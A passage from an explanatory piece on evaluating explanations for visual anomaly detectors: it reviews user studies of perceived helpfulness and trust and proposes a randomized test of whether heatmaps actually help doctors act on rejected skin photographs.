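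Other studies measure people's opinions of explanations. In *Explainable Visual Anomaly Detection via Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025), 32 graduate students and researchers rated how helpful explanations of anomalies were. The new method scored higher than one rival that shows heatmaps and level with another that shows none, but participants mostly saw different images for each method. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) examines perceived understanding and trust with 128 participants. One of its examples, a heatmap of a circuit board, comes with a warning that it shows where the model detected an anomaly, but not why. There is evidence that people find explanations useful even when their performance hardly improves, so these ratings can't settle whether the explanations work.

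A direct test would randomly assign doctors to see a rejection alone, a rejection with the real heatmap, or a rejection with a central blob presented in the same way. It would measure how often they correctly choose to clean the skin and retake the picture, refer the patient, or override the system. Some of the photographs should be ordinary ones that the detector rejected by mistake, to show whether the explanation helps doctors notice the error or persuades them to accept it. If the blob works as well as the real map, any benefit comes from seeing a heatmap, regardless of what it highlights.
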